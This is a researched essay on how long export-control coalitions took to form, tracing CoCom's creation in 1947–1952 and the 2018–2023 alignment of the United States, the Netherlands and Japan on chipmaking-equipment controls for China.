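# How quickly technology-denial coalitions have formed, from CoCom to chip controls

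## What is a technology-denial coalition, and how can its speed be measured?

A technology-denial coalition is a group of states that coordinate their export controls to keep a technology from a named rival or rivals. The best-known example is the Coordinating Committee in Paris, or CoCom, through which the United States and its allies agreed between 1950 and 1994 which goods they would not sell to communist states. A much newer one links the United States, the Netherlands and Japan, which restrict sales to China of machines for making advanced computer chips. Members of these coalitions promise each other less than military allies do, because they agree to refuse certain customers but not to fight. They might therefore come together faster than alliances, and perhaps drift apart faster too. Whether they do depends to a surprising degree on which dates one picks for the beginning and the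 end.

Some export arrangements, such as the Wassenaar Arrangement, fall outside the definition. Wassenaar dates from 1996 and has 42 member states. They maintain common lists of arms and sensitive civilian goods, but each member decides alone whether to approve a sale, and any one member can block a new entry on the lists. The arrangement targets no named rival state, and Russia is a member. In *The Return of Export Controls* (2023), the trade economist Chad Bown describes its purpose as keeping certain products from rogue actors and fighting terrorism.

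### Licences and dual-use goods

An export control forbids selling listed goods, software or know-how abroad without a government licence. Under European Union rules, summarised in EUR-Lex's *Dual-use export controls*, an exporter applying for a licence must tell the authorities what the item is for, who will use it and in which country. The narrowest licence lets one exporter sell to one user for up to two years. For some trade with close partners such as Japan and the United States, the EU issues general licences instead.

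Most of the goods at issue are dual-use, meaning they have both civilian and military uses. The EU's list of such goods ranges from nuclear materials to computers, lasers and navigation equipment. A machine tool that shapes large pieces of metal can cut propellers for tankers or submarines, so governments can't tell from the tool alone how a buyer will use it. They mostly want civilian trade to continue, so they ask to review sales in advance, then approve some and refuse others.

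That discretion makes controls hard to date. Officials can leave the published list unchanged but judge applications more harshly, moving from "case by case" review to a "presumption of denial", which in practice is a ban. The Dutch government might never publish such a change, according to *Clues to the U.S.-Dutch-Japanese Semiconductor Export Controls Deal*, an analysis from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS).

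### Why one country's ban fails

A ban works only as long as nobody else sells the same thing. If another country's firms replace the forbidden sales, which is called backfilling, the target still gets its goods and the banning state's companies lose a market to their competitors. Bown raised this objection to the US controls of 7 October 2022 on advanced chips and chipmaking equipment for China (the October 2022 rules), which the US at first imposed alone.

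A US-only ban also risks leading foreign companies to make products they don't already make. CSIS explains that Dutch and Japanese companies had stayed out of the types of equipment that American firms dominated, because entering would have cost billions of dollars in research for a small share of the market. A US-only ban removes the American competitor from a large and growing market, which may make that research worth paying for. CSIS judged that China would probably have needed decades to replace the American machines by itself, but might have needed only a year or two with Dutch or Japanese help. Nobody can check these analysts' estimates, but the gap between them is large enough that it would remain even if they were considerably wrong.

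Trade data give some evidence of backfilling, in which foreign suppliers replace American ones. Bonnet, Ciani and Zaurino (2026), in *The unintended effects of U.S. export controls on the semiconductor supply chain*, matched unilateral US measures against monthly export figures. They found that American chip exports fell significantly, while exports of chipmaking equipment from the EU, Japan and Singapore rose significantly. This does not show that each foreign machine replaced an American one, because buyers who expect more bans will stock up from every supplier still willing to sell. More directly, a congressional investigation found that differences between American, Dutch and Japanese rules had let non-US suppliers sell to some Chinese firms that US companies could not serve, according to ARY News' *US lawmakers call for broader ban on chipmaking tool sales to China*.

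In 1991 a panel of the US National Academies, which advise the American government on science, called the widespread use of unilateral controls counterproductive in a world where many countries have advanced technology. Its *Key Findings and Conclusions of the Panel* allows an exception for a unilateral control that would be effective by itself, or that might change other countries' positions within a relatively short time. Speed matters in the second case because a state that moves first starts losing sales on the day its rule takes effect, and its partners' firms can fill the gap until their governments follow.

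### What a chip factory buys, and from whom

A chip factory builds chips in layers on a disc of silicon called a wafer. For each layer, machines deposit a thin film of material, coat it with a light-sensitive chemical, print a pattern on it with light, and etch away what the pattern leaves exposed. Turning a wafer into finished chips takes up to six months and hundreds of steps, according to the *2025 Annual Report* of ASML, the Dutch company that dominates the printing step.

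Few firms can make chipmaking equipment. TechInsights' *Top IC Manufacturing Equipment Suppliers in 2025* values the world market at $136.2 billion and lists ASML, Applied Materials, Lam Research, Tokyo Electron and KLA as the five largest suppliers. ASML is Dutch, Tokyo Electron is Japanese and the other three are American. American firms dominate or are the only suppliers of several kinds of deposition, etching and inspection equipment. But the Netherlands and Japan together held more than 99 per cent of the 2019 world market for the machines that print patterns on wafers, according to CSIS. A coalition to deny chipmaking equipment therefore needs very few members, but they must include the United States, the Netherlands and Japan.

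The printing step is lithography. A lithography machine shines light through or off a master pattern, shrinks the image and focuses it on the wafer. How fine a line it can print follows from a formula known as the Rayleigh criterion:

CD = k₁ × λ / NA

CD, the critical dimension, is the smallest feature the machine can print. λ is the wavelength of the light, NA (numerical aperture) describes how well the optics gather and focus that light, and k₁ covers the other optical and process techniques. Printing finer features therefore takes a shorter wavelength or better optics. The older machines still in use work with ultraviolet light of 365, 248 or 193 nanometres (billionths of a metre), and most of them are called deep ultraviolet, or DUV, machines. Immersion DUV machines also use 193-nanometre light but hold a thin layer of water between the lens and the wafer, which raises NA. The most advanced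 machines use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres. According to ASML's *Light and lasers*, they produce it by firing lasers at falling droplets of molten tin 50,000 times a second. ASML is the only company that builds EUV machines.

These types overlap more than a control list implies. A factory can print finer patterns on an immersion machine by exposing the same layer several times. This technique, multiple patterning, takes more steps and costs more than a single EUV exposure, but it gives a factory barred only from EUV a slower way to print fine patterns. Factories also keep using older types alongside newer ones. According to ASML's *DUV lithography systems*, a chip may have one or two difficult layers that need EUV, while older and cheaper machines can often print the rest.

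The foreign direct product rule lets the United States control some equipment and chips that foreign companies make abroad. *Part 734* of the export regulations from the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export control office, sets out the rule. A foreign-made item can come under US jurisdiction if it is the direct product of specified American technology or software, or if it came from a plant whose essential equipment is itself a product of such technology. Usually, the item must also be of a certain kind or be going to a certain country or user. An item under US jurisdiction does not always need a licence to be sold; other parts of the regulations determine when it does.

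Akin Gump's *US Government Clarifies, Reorganizes and Renames Descriptions of How Foreign-Produced Items*, a law firm's guide to the rule, dates the original version to May 1959. Washington has therefore long been able to bind foreign companies without waiting for their governments. Bown doubts that this approach can last among democracies, whose leaders have to persuade their own voters that a control serves their security. The National Academies panel heard many anecdotes of foreign manufacturers avoiding American suppliers to escape related US rules on reselling American goods to third countries. When measuring how quickly a coalition formed, it matters that a Dutch firm's compliance with an American rule is not evidence that the Dutch government has joined.

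### Five dates and a clock

One can try to date five events in the formation of every denial coalition: the lead state (the one that wants the coalition) makes its first request to partners, its own controls take effect, the governments reach political agreement, the first partner rule takes effect, and, some time later, all partner rules are in force. Formation time is the interval between two of these events, and a figure for it means little unless both are named.

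The order can vary, because a lead state may make its first request before or after it acts. The marks also differ in how easily outsiders can see them. The first request is usually a private conversation, which historians may find in an archive decades later and journalists may never find. A published rule has an exact publication date, but it may take effect months later. The date of political agreement is the hardest of the five to establish. On 24 January 2023 Bown wrote that agreement with the Dutch and Japanese governments had proved elusive, but by the end of that month the three countries had a deal. Some officials told CSIS that "understanding" was a better word for it, since details remained open, and CSIS expected the Dutch and Japanese rules to take months more. The date for "all partner rules" depends on which countries count as partners. Adding a country to the list afterwards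 can make the coalition count as slower, or even unfinished.

The formation of a military alliance has three comparable stages. First talks correspond to the first request, and signature of the treaty corresponds to political agreement. Entry into force, when the treaty begins to bind its members, corresponds to the day when all partner rules apply. The lead state's own controls have no counterpart in an alliance. The first partner rule usually has none either, because a treaty normally binds no one until enough signatories have ratified it, whereas an export control starts to work as soon as one government applies it.

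An invented case shows how much the choice matters. Suppose country A wants countries B and C to stop selling a certain machine to a rival.

| Mark for the coalition | Matching mark for an alliance | Invented date | Months since first request | Months since A's own controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First request to partners | First talks | March 2030 | 0 | – |
| Lead state's own controls in force | None | June 2031 | 15 | 0 |
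| Political agreement | Signature | September 2031 | 18 | 3 |
| First partner rule in force (B) | None | January 2032 | 22 | 7 |
| All partner rules in force (B and C) | Entry into force | March 2033 | 36 | 21 |

An admirer of A's diplomacy can accurately say that the coalition took three months, counting from A's own controls to the agreement. A critic can just as accurately say three years, counting from the first request to the day C's rule took effect. Suppose the same countries also negotiate a defence treaty, which they sign 14 months after first talks and bring into force after 20. Measured from the first request or first talks, the alliance is faster both to an agreement (14 months against 18) and to rules that bind everyone (20 months against 36). The coalition looks nearly seven times as fast as the alliance if its three months from A's controls to the agreement are compared with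 the treaty's 20 months from first talks to entry into force.

Even comparable milestones can take different amounts of effort to reach. Ratifying a treaty commonly requires a parliamentary vote, while an export rule may need only ministers' approval. CSIS found that the Dutch cabinet could, in certain cases, impose new licence requirements without a vote in parliament.

### How a control loses force

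A denial coalition aims to delay its target, and a control weakens as the delay it causes shrinks. Members can loosen a control by taking goods off the list, approving more exceptions or no longer checking where shipments end up. The delay also shrinks when the target adapts, whether by stockpiling before a ban, buying through front companies, copying foreign machines or developing its own. Adaptation can happen even when no member changes its rules.

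The two can also happen together. At the end of the Cold War, the National Academies panel reported that European support for dual-use controls beyond the short term was disappearing rapidly, in effect predicting that the controls would loosen. It also concluded, from evidence that included classified material, that the Soviet Union and its allies had continued diversion, the illegal rerouting of goods to a forbidden buyer, through 1990.

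Counting the items on a coalition's embargo list, the goods its members have agreed not to sell, gives only a rough measure of how strict its controls are. A shorter list suggests loosening, but some entries matter far more than others. The Wassenaar list, for example, covers lithography machines that use light with a wavelength shorter than 193 nanometres. It does not cover immersion DUV machines, which use light of exactly 193 nanometres and also fall outside the list's separate resolution limit. Changing that one entry would matter more to a chip factory than deleting dozens of others.

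Goods can also get through while the control list stays unchanged. In 1981 a Soviet importer, working with KGB agents and trading companies, approached the Japanese firm Toshiba Machine for tools to finish submarine propellers. Toshiba Machine supplied them and the Norwegian state company Kongsberg helped calibrate them, both in breach of CoCom's controls. The resulting propellers were so quiet that the US Navy had trouble tracking the submarines. The details came out only in 1987, and Bown cites one estimate that new tracking capabilities would cost $8 billion. A count of listed items over those six years would not have revealed the breach. The case is also hard to classify as either adaptation or loosening, because the follow-up investigations found that few NATO members were adequately enforcing their own rules.

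Counting banned sales, or the trade that disappears after a ban, has other faults. One is that buyers shift to whatever remains legal. The House Select Committee on the CCP reported in *New Investigation Reveals U.S. and Allied Companies Boosted the CCP's Semiconductor Industry* (2025) that China appeared to be stockpiling lithography machines just below the restricted level. ARY News put lawful Chinese purchases from the five big toolmakers at $38 billion, 66 per cent more than in 2022. Another fault is that machines already bought last a long time. ASML estimates that about 95 per cent of the systems it has sold in the past 30 years are still in use, so a factory that bought early can keep making chips long after sales stop.

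A fall in foreign suppliers' sales is just as hard to interpret, because the target may be going without the technology or may have found a domestic supplier. TechInsights notes that Chinese equipment makers gained from the openings foreign suppliers left as they reduced their presence in China. In that case, the same drop in sales reflects both the denial and the start of China's adaptation to it.

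Ideally, one would measure how much later the target reaches a given capability because of the controls, which requires estimating when it would have reached that capability without them. This is especially hard for China because reducing dependence on foreign chipmaking equipment was official policy before the American controls of April 2018, as CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls* points out. A Chinese factory that installs a Chinese-made etching machine today may be responding to the controls or carrying out the earlier policy.

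## How long did CoCom take to form?

CoCom took about 29 months to form, counting from December 1947, when the US government decided to restrict its own exports to the Soviet bloc, to May 1950, when the member governments approved common lists. It took about 21 months if counted from August 1948, when Washington told its officials in Europe to open talks with the allies. Most of the dates come from the US Commerce Department's *The Consultative Group* (1955), a secret staff study that the government released in 2001. Telegrams and parliamentary records from the time fill some gaps, but they also make it harder to date the first request to the allies.

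### From an American decision to common lists

On 17 December 1947 the National Security Council called for immediate controls on exporting goods to the Soviet bloc if they were scarce in the United States or would add to the bloc's military potential. Licensing began eleven weeks later, on 1 March 1948, before officials had settled which goods to refuse. According to the US Commerce Department's *Export Controls to Eastern Europe* (1948), a memorandum by Assistant Secretary David Bruce, every shipment to the Soviet Union and its satellites needed an individual licence, and the department used its discretion while a committee worked out a policy. Bruce added that the department could not stop other countries from re-exporting American goods to the east. Britain and others had signed trade agreements that let the Soviet Union buy materials Washington didn't want Americans to sell.

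On 26 March the Cabinet decided to seek similar controls from Canada and the main alternative suppliers in Western Europe. No one received orders to negotiate until five months later, on 27 August, when the State Department and the Economic Cooperation Administration (ECA), which ran the Marshall Plan for European recovery aid, instructed the ECA's representative in Europe to open discussions. Officials needed some of that time to decide what to ask for, since the committee working on the first American control lists did not report until 4 May (Michael Mastanduno, *Trade as a strategic weapon*, 1988).

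That may not have been the first approach. In March 1949 Harold Wilson, the minister responsible for British trade, told Parliament that his government had been in touch with the Americans for nine or ten months about a clause in the Marshall Plan law (Hansard, 1949). The clause required limited controls parallel to the American ones, so the two governments were already discussing such controls in May or June 1948. Those talks may not have included a request for a shared embargo, so 27 August remains the first date on which American officials certainly had orders to ask the Europeans for one.

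ECA missions then negotiated with one government at a time. The first collective meeting took place without the United States. In a telegram of 24 January 1949, Siegbert (1949), deputy head of the ECA mission in London, reported that France, at Britain's suggestion, had called a meeting in Paris a week earlier with Britain, Italy, the Netherlands, Belgium, Sweden and Switzerland. The organisers left out the British and American occupation zones of Germany, partly because they thought the other countries would be more reticent with an American in the room. Early that year Britain and France also drew up a joint list, based on the American lists but much shorter.

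Britain introduced its own controls well before any committee existed. It began licensing strategic goods in April 1949 and by July was generally blocking their export to Eastern Europe, according to a cable to the Australian government from the British minister Philip Noel-Baker (1949), in *Control of Exports of Strategic Materials to Communist China*. Italy may have acted even earlier. American officials told the British in January that Italy was already applying controls. The British replied that these would be only partly effective, whatever decrees existed on paper.

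In July and August 1949 American officials discussed the differences between the lists with the British, then with the French and the Dutch, but by then they had concluded that separate talks would not be enough. In October the United States, Britain, France, Italy, the Netherlands and Belgium met informally in Paris and formed the Consultative Group, a body of ministers or their representatives, to set general policy. In November, with Denmark and Norway observing, they made it permanent. In January 1950, with Canada now attending, the group agreed to create a permanent working committee, CoCom, and to invite West Germany. CoCom first met in February, and in May the Consultative Group approved its lists and basic principles.

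| Step | Date | Months since previous step | Months since the US decision | Months since the order to open talks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| National Security Council decision | 17 December 1947 | – | 0 | – |
| US licensing in force | 1 March 1948 | 2.5 | 2.5 | – |
| Cabinet decides to seek parallel controls | 26 March 1948 | 1 | 3 | – |
| Order to open talks in Europe | 27 August 1948 | 5 | 8 | 0 |
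| First European meeting, without the US | 17 January 1949 | 5 | 13 | 5 |
| British licensing in force | April 1949 | 3 | 16 | 8 |
| US technical talks with Britain, then France and the Netherlands | July–August 1949 | 3 | 19 | 11 |
| Consultative Group formed | October 1949 | 3 | 22 | 14 |
| Consultative Group made permanent | November 1949 | 1 | 23 | 15 |
| Agreement to create CoCom | January 1950 | 2 | 25 | 17 |
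| First CoCom meeting | February 1950 | 1 | 26 | 18 |
| Common lists approved | May 1950 | 3 | 29 | 21 |

The sources mostly give only the month for the later steps, so the intervals can be off by a few weeks, but it is still clear which stages took longest. Washington took eight months to turn its decision into an order to negotiate. Fourteen months of mostly separate talks followed. Once the main governments met together, they approved lists in seven more months. The separate talks had already made some progress, and the Soviet blockade of Berlin, the Soviet atomic test and the communist victory in China had also made agreement easier.

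The nearest equivalent to a date of political agreement is January 1950, 22 months after American licensing began. Britain's licensing came into force after 13 months, nine months before the agreement it is supposed to have followed, and the lists were approved after 26. No comparable date exists for all the partners' rules, because approval in Paris bound no exporter until each government had written the list into its own regulations. *East-West Trade Trends*, a 1954 report to Congress by the Foreign Operations Administration, dates effective Western controls to the 1950s and no earlier. The agency had a reason to favour a late date, because it was arguing that Soviet policy, not Western restrictions, had depressed trade between East and West.

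### When did CoCom begin?

The Office of Technology Assessment, a research agency of Congress, dates the start of CoCom's operations to 1 January 1950 in *Multilateral Export Control Policy* (1979), written almost three decades later. The Commerce study, written only five years after the events, puts the decision to create the committee in January and its first meeting in February. February is more convincing. On 12 January the US State Department (1950) was still telling its missions in Latin America that negotiations with the Western Europeans were in progress, which would be an odd way to describe a committee already at work.

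Nobody seems to have explained the discrepancy. The 1979 account cites a 1968 book by Gunnar Adler-Karlsson, the first comprehensive history of CoCom. The historian Niklas Jensen-Eriksen points out in *No room for neutrality?* (2019) that Adler-Karlsson had no access to confidential government papers. The 1 January date may therefore be a guess that later writers repeated. It may also be a formal starting date that the members chose at their January meeting.

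Some histories, including Wallerstein and Snyder's *The Evolution of U.S. Export Control Policy* and Lind and Mastanduno's *Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025), date CoCom's creation to 1949. That year fits the Consultative Group, under which CoCom worked, better than CoCom itself. Using October 1949 as the end point instead of February 1950 shortens the formation time by four months.

### What slowed the talks

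Some Western European countries depended on the Eastern bloc for grain, timber and coal, and sold it goods in return. Mastanduno cites an American estimate from May 1948 that Western Europe would have to import $5–6 billion of goods from Eastern Europe during the recovery programme and export about as much. Washington was therefore asking its allies to restrict trade that its own recovery plan relied on. *Swimming with the coelacanth* (2024), a history of British export controls, gives the example of Soviet timber, which Britain needed for housing and could pay for partly in machinery. Machinery was among the goods the Americans most wanted to restrict.

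The Americans and Europeans also disagreed about the purpose of an embargo. The American list 1A covered goods of direct military use and goods containing advanced technology, while list 1B covered goods of general industrial importance. The allies were broadly willing to withhold the first kind, but mostly did not accept that they should also withhold whatever strengthened Soviet industry. Even list 1A caused disagreement. By January 1949 the British had put 101 of its 161 items on their own draft list, and were either still studying the rest or not recommending them for control. A year later list 1A had grown to 167 items and list 1B to about 300.

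Several governments worried about how Moscow would react. Siegbert's British contacts told the ECA that the other countries were anxious not to appear to be declaring economic warfare. The British list was supposed to be secret, but Polish negotiators knew about it and practically asked for a copy. Mastanduno names Norway, Denmark and Belgium as especially wary, because they were exposed to Soviet attack and the Germans had occupied them only a few years before.

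British officials also had a tactical reason to wait. They feared that if they published their list before the others had adopted controls, Britain would lose ground to competitors in trade talks with the east, and its shorter list would become the most anyone else would agree to. Siegbert thought a delay of up to four weeks might help, but that a longer one would encourage foot-dragging. British licensing began in April, more than two months after the telegram.

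The law was less of an obstacle in Britain than elsewhere. A 1939 act giving the government wartime powers over exports was still in force, so ministers could act by order, but the Foreign Office insisted that the order contain no hint of discrimination. Officials planned to require licences for every destination and then issue open licences for the Commonwealth, the Americas and Western Europe, which would target the east without naming it. According to the Office of Technology Assessment, other governments doubted that the proposed embargo was legal, and many thought that joining would compromise their neutrality.

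Sweden and Switzerland attended the Paris meeting of January 1949 but refused to join CoCom. Both governments argued that membership would be incompatible with their neutrality policies, although, as Jensen-Eriksen explains, international law did not prevent neutral states from limiting their trade in peacetime. Their absence made the list harder to agree on, because both countries could manufacture many of the goods and CoCom's European members feared they would supply what members withheld. Sweden promised in October 1950 to prevent re-exports of Western strategic goods to the Soviet Union. It gave broader, unofficial assurances in June 1951, after the United States had limited and delayed supplies of strategic materials to Sweden. If Sweden counts as a partner, the coalition took 34 months to form after the August 1948 order, rather than 21.

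### An agreement without a treaty

CoCom had no treaty and possibly no written agreement of any kind. Its members made decisions unanimously but had no legal duty to carry them out. Lind and Mastanduno call it a gentlemen's agreement, a form chosen because some governments wanted to play down their discrimination against the Soviet bloc. Governments could join without asking their parliaments to ratify anything and keep describing their controls as purely national policy.

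On 25 April 1950, the British trade minister Arthur Bottomley told Philips Price, a member of Parliament, that Britain and the United States had not yet agreed on the types of goods that could go to the Soviet Union (Hansard, 1950). Bottomley said security controls were a matter for His Majesty's Government, though it kept in close touch with the Americans and its main partners in Western Europe.

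CoCom had been meeting for about two months by then. Bottomley's answer was defensible in a narrow sense, because there was no treaty, the Consultative Group would not approve the lists until May, and Britain did issue its own licences. But readers could not have guessed from it that a permanent committee was at work in Paris. No minister could have given such an answer if the members had signed a public treaty.

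Other governments also needed secrecy. Swiss officials warned the Americans in 1949 that if their discussions became public, Switzerland would have to flatly deny any intention of cooperating. The Office of Technology Assessment reports a suggestion that more publicity might have forced some members to leave CoCom, because of pressure at home or conflict with their own laws. It is impossible to say how many months the secrecy saved, but even with it, the governments needed 17 months from the order to open talks to the agreement on a committee.

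### What the Korean War changed

The Korean War began on 25 June 1950, the month after the Consultative Group approved the lists. CoCom's embargo list grew from 86 items in November 1949 to 270 in November 1951 and 285 in January 1952. These figures, which the Office of Technology Assessment took from the researchers Richard Cupitt and John McIntyre, are estimates from published national lists and private interviews. They include no count between November 1949 and November 1951, so they don't show how many items the members had added by May 1950.

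There are other reasons to think the Korean War mattered a great deal. Mastanduno notes that before the war, American officials had little success persuading the allies to give defence a higher priority. The attack in Korea made a Soviet attack in Europe seem more likely, although that fear may not have been well founded. In *Cold Economic Warfare* (2009), the historian Tor Egil Førland attributes the longer lists to pressure from Congress and the Commerce Department after the war broke out. Fear and American pressure rose together, so it is difficult to tell how much each contributed. Anyone who regards the 86-item list as too limited to count as a real embargo could date CoCom's formation to January 1952 instead, 41 months after the order to open talks.

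The Office of Technology Assessment lists seven original members: the United States, Britain, France, Italy, the Netherlands, Belgium and Luxembourg. By its account, Norway, Denmark, Canada and West Germany joined in early 1950, Portugal in 1952, and Greece, Turkey and Japan in 1953. The date for Japan looks a little late, because the Commerce study lists Japan as a permanent member of a committee on China that first met in 1952.

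The United States had wanted controls on trade with China before the Korean War. Lewis Douglas (1949), the American ambassador in London, reported a first session of talks with the British about them in June 1949. In March 1950 the US State Department asked Belgium, France and the Netherlands to apply the agreed list to China and North Korea too, partly because Eastern European buyers might otherwise obtain forbidden goods through those two countries. It proposed that governments refuse to sell listed goods to either country by default and consult each other about exceptions.

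After China entered the Korean War, the United States banned all exports to it. A 1951 National Security Council draft policy, *U.S. Policies and Programs in the Economic Field*, recommended keeping that ban while continuing to license trade with the Soviet Union and Eastern Europe. Even allies that adhered to a United Nations resolution calling for an embargo on China did not feel obliged to stop all trade with it. But the allies accepted a special China list, and from 1952 to 1957 they controlled exports to China more strictly than exports to the Soviet bloc, a gap known as the China differential.

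To run these controls, the Consultative Group told CoCom to set up a China Committee, or ChinCom. Accounts differ on the month, but November 1952 is preferable because the Commerce study was written less than three years later and gives exact days, with the instruction on 19 November and the first meeting on 29 November. All members could take part, but only the United States, Britain, France, Canada and Japan had permanent seats, which was meant to speed up business and spare the smaller delegations. The ten days between the instruction and the first meeting are a misleading measure of how quickly ChinCom formed, because it was a new committee inside an existing organisation and the Americans had first discussed controls on China with the British 41 months before it met.

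### Imposed or bargained?

Historians disagree about how freely the allies joined. Adler-Karlsson thought the United States had pressed them into it by implicitly threatening to withhold aid. The Office of Technology Assessment likewise attributes CoCom's creation to American economic leverage. Frank Cain's *Economic Statecraft during the Cold War* says that European countries had to adopt similar bans to keep their Marshall aid but then negotiated over which goods to include.

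Mastanduno shows that the US government was itself divided. In early 1950, officials in the Commerce and Defense departments, frustrated by the allies' reluctance, suggested coercing them if top-level talks failed. The State Department opposed this, and its view ultimately became American policy.

David Bruce, who had written the 1948 memorandum, was ambassador to France by July 1950, when he complained in a telegram that the State Department was implicitly threatening to withhold American equipment from countries that would not accept its view of which goods were strategic (Bruce 1950). He thought this inconsistent with the policy of voluntary agreement that the United States had followed since August 1948. The department had held up a licence to sell machinery for making ball bearings to Italy, which had cooperated fully, but had approved one for Britain, which was leading the opposition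 to American proposals in CoCom.

The early lists look more like the result of bargaining than of American dictation. Førland emphasises that the United States wanted a wider embargo than its allies did. By November 1949 the allies had agreed to 86 items, only about half the number on list 1A, and list 1B had another 300 or so. The two sides may have divided goods into items differently, but that seems unlikely to explain so large a gap. American aid probably better explains why the Europeans negotiated than what they agreed to. In an earlier article, *'Economic Warfare' and 'Strategic Goods'*, Førland (1991) argues that if Western governments really believed the Soviet Union was bent on aggressive expansion, the logical policy was to cut off all trade with Eastern Europe. The Western Europeans never did so, probably because they feared the political and economic consequences.

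## How long did the United States, the Netherlands and Japan take to align on chipmaking equipment?

The Netherlands and Japan reached an understanding with the United States on 27 January 2023, 112 days after the United States imposed its controls on advanced chips and chipmaking equipment for China on 7 October 2022. Both countries had new rules in force by 1 September 2023, 329 days after the American controls. The coalition is usually dated from those controls, but American officials had been asking the Dutch government since 2018 to keep lithography machines out of China. Counting from those first requests, the understanding took more than four years and the rules nearly five.

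### The EUV licence of 2018

In 2018 the Dutch government gave ASML a licence to sell an EUV machine to a Chinese customer. Press reports identified the buyer as Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC), China's biggest chipmaker. The United States began its campaign against the sale after the licence was granted, according to Alper, Sterling and Nellis's *Trump administration pressed Dutch hard to cancel China chip-equipment sale* (2020), a Reuters story that relies mainly on unnamed sources.

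The United States first looked for a way to stop the sale on its own. At the time, it could require a licence for many foreign-made high-tech products if American components made up more than 25 per cent of their value. The Commerce Department audited the EUV machine and, by one source's account, found that it fell below the threshold. American officials therefore had to persuade the Dutch, and held at least four rounds of talks with them, including meetings at the Dutch embassy in Washington in late 2018 and January 2019. In June 2019 Mike Pompeo, the Secretary of State, urged the Dutch prime minister, Mark Rutte, to block the sale. When Rutte visited the White House on 18 July, the Americans handed over an intelligence report on what might follow if China acquired the technology.

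By then ASML's licence had already expired, unused, on 30 June. The Dutch government granted no new one in the next eight weeks, the usual period for considering a renewal. If the first talks took place in the last three months of 2018, Washington got what it wanted in roughly seven to eleven months. The timing suggests American pressure decided the matter, but Dutch officials declined to discuss individual licences.

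Later accounts of the episode differ on when the restrictions began and whether they were Dutch or American. AEI's *The Lithography Loophole* (2026) calls it a Dutch ban in force since 2019. Mayer Brown's *Japan and the Netherlands Agree to New Restrictions on Exports* (2023), a law firm's briefing, dates the Dutch restrictions to 2018, while Fortune (2024) attributes them to American rules imposed in 2019. The better year is 2019, because the expiry date comes from the Dutch government's public licence database. The failed audit makes an American rule unlikely.

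"Ban" is also imprecise, because the Dutch government adopted no new rule. EUV machines were already on the Wassenaar list, so ministers only had to withhold a licence. Restricting immersion DUV machines, which were not on the list, would take a new rule.

### From one machine to a class of machines

The next recorded step came on 18 December 2020, when the Dutch cabinet adopted a special framework for judging exports of semiconductor technology and informed parliament in confidence. The trade minister, Liesje Schreinemacher, first described it publicly in a letter of 1 December 2022, which is in the Dutch lower house's papers on arms exports (Tweede Kamer, *Wapenexportbeleid*, 2022). The framework aims to prevent unwanted uses such as weapons, avoid strategic dependencies and preserve Dutch technological leadership. The cabinet had therefore worked out its own reasons for withholding chipmaking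 equipment almost two years before the October 2022 rules, but it did so after the EUV dispute, and American arguments may have influenced it.

In 2021 the US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, an expert group advising the government, proposed a coalition similar to the one that later formed. It recommended that the United States, the Netherlands and Japan align their export licensing and deny licenses by default for sales of EUV and immersion DUV machines to China. According to the recommendation as quoted by CSIS, the commission wanted to slow Chinese production of the most advanced chips and limit Chinese firms' ability to repair or replace equipment they already had. At the time only EUV machines faced restrictions, as van Gerven noted in *US report recommends sinking more ASML exports to China*.

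The first reported US request to the Dutch about DUV machines reportedly came on 1 June 2022, but it has no official confirmation. That September Laurens Dassen, a member of parliament, asked Schreinemacher whether Don Graves, the US deputy commerce secretary, had requested a ban on DUV exports on that date. Schreinemacher replied on 8 November that the conversation was confidential, but did not dispute that it had taken place (Tweede Kamer, *Vragen van het lid Dassen (Volt)*, 2022).

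It is even harder to date the first request to Japan. Dassen described Japan as supporting the proposed ban, which would mean that Tokyo knew of it by mid-September 2022. Swanson's New York Times report, *Netherlands and Japan Said to Join U.S. in Curbing Chip Technology* (2023), also describes American officials pressing both governments well before October 2022, but gives no month.

### What the October 2022 rules covered

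The American rules aimed to stop Chinese companies from making three kinds of advanced chip: logic chips, which process data, at the 16-nanometre generation or below; DRAM, a computer's working memory, at 18 nanometres or below; and NAND, which keeps data when the power is off, with 128 or more layers. The term "16-nanometre" refers to a generation of manufacturing technology and no longer measures any particular part of the chip.

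To enforce these limits, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2022) combined three controls. It required a licence to sell anyone in China any of eleven types of equipment that only advanced factories use. It also required a licence to sell any other item under US jurisdiction if the seller knew that it was going to a Chinese factory making chips beyond the limits. American citizens, residents and companies also needed a licence to support such a factory, even if they only serviced foreign machines that contained nothing American.

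CSIS illustrates the first two controls with SMIC, which made 14-nanometre chips at some factories and 28-nanometre and older chips at others. The 14-nanometre factories could no longer expect to buy any American equipment. The others could not buy the eleven listed types of equipment but could still buy general-purpose tools. An American supplier therefore had to know what a factory made as well as what it was ordering.

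Officials would review most licence applications with a presumption of denial, but would decide case by case when the factory in China belonged to a company based in the United States or a trusted country. Soon after the rules appeared, Taiwanese and South Korean companies received one-year authorisations to keep supplying their factories in China. The bureau predicted 1,700 extra licence applications a year, most of them because the same package restricted sales of advanced chips and supercomputer parts. It expected only about 50 to result from the newly listed equipment.

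The equipment controls took effect on 7 October, the limits on Americans' activities on 12 October, and the new foreign direct product rules for chips and supercomputers on 21 October. Citing urgency, the bureau skipped the usual prior public comment period and invited comments afterwards. It called the new control unilateral and promised to replace it if a multilateral export control regime adopted one of its own.

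### Why Washington moved first

CSIS gives two reasons why the United States acted without its allies. Chinese chipmakers were buying equipment as fast as they could because they expected controls, so each further month of negotiation would have let them buy more. Reuters had reported on 12 September that broader American restrictions were coming, which gave buyers almost four weeks' warning. The administration also wanted to show the Dutch and Japanese that it would not ask them to bear costs that American companies were not bearing.

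A third reason may be that asking first had not worked. If Graves made the reported request on 1 June, Washington waited 128 days before acting. The Dutch had announced nothing by then. CSIS says the administration designed its rules after consulting key allies, but that does not mean the allies had agreed to them. By October, the administration may have had to choose between acting alone and continuing to wait.

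The United States could act alone because no foreign firms could replace American ones in the eleven listed types of equipment. American officials knew that acting alone could not work for long. One told Reuters that the controls would lose effectiveness unless other countries joined, according to CSIS's *Understanding U.S. Allies’ Current Legal Authority*, a later comparison of the three countries' powers.

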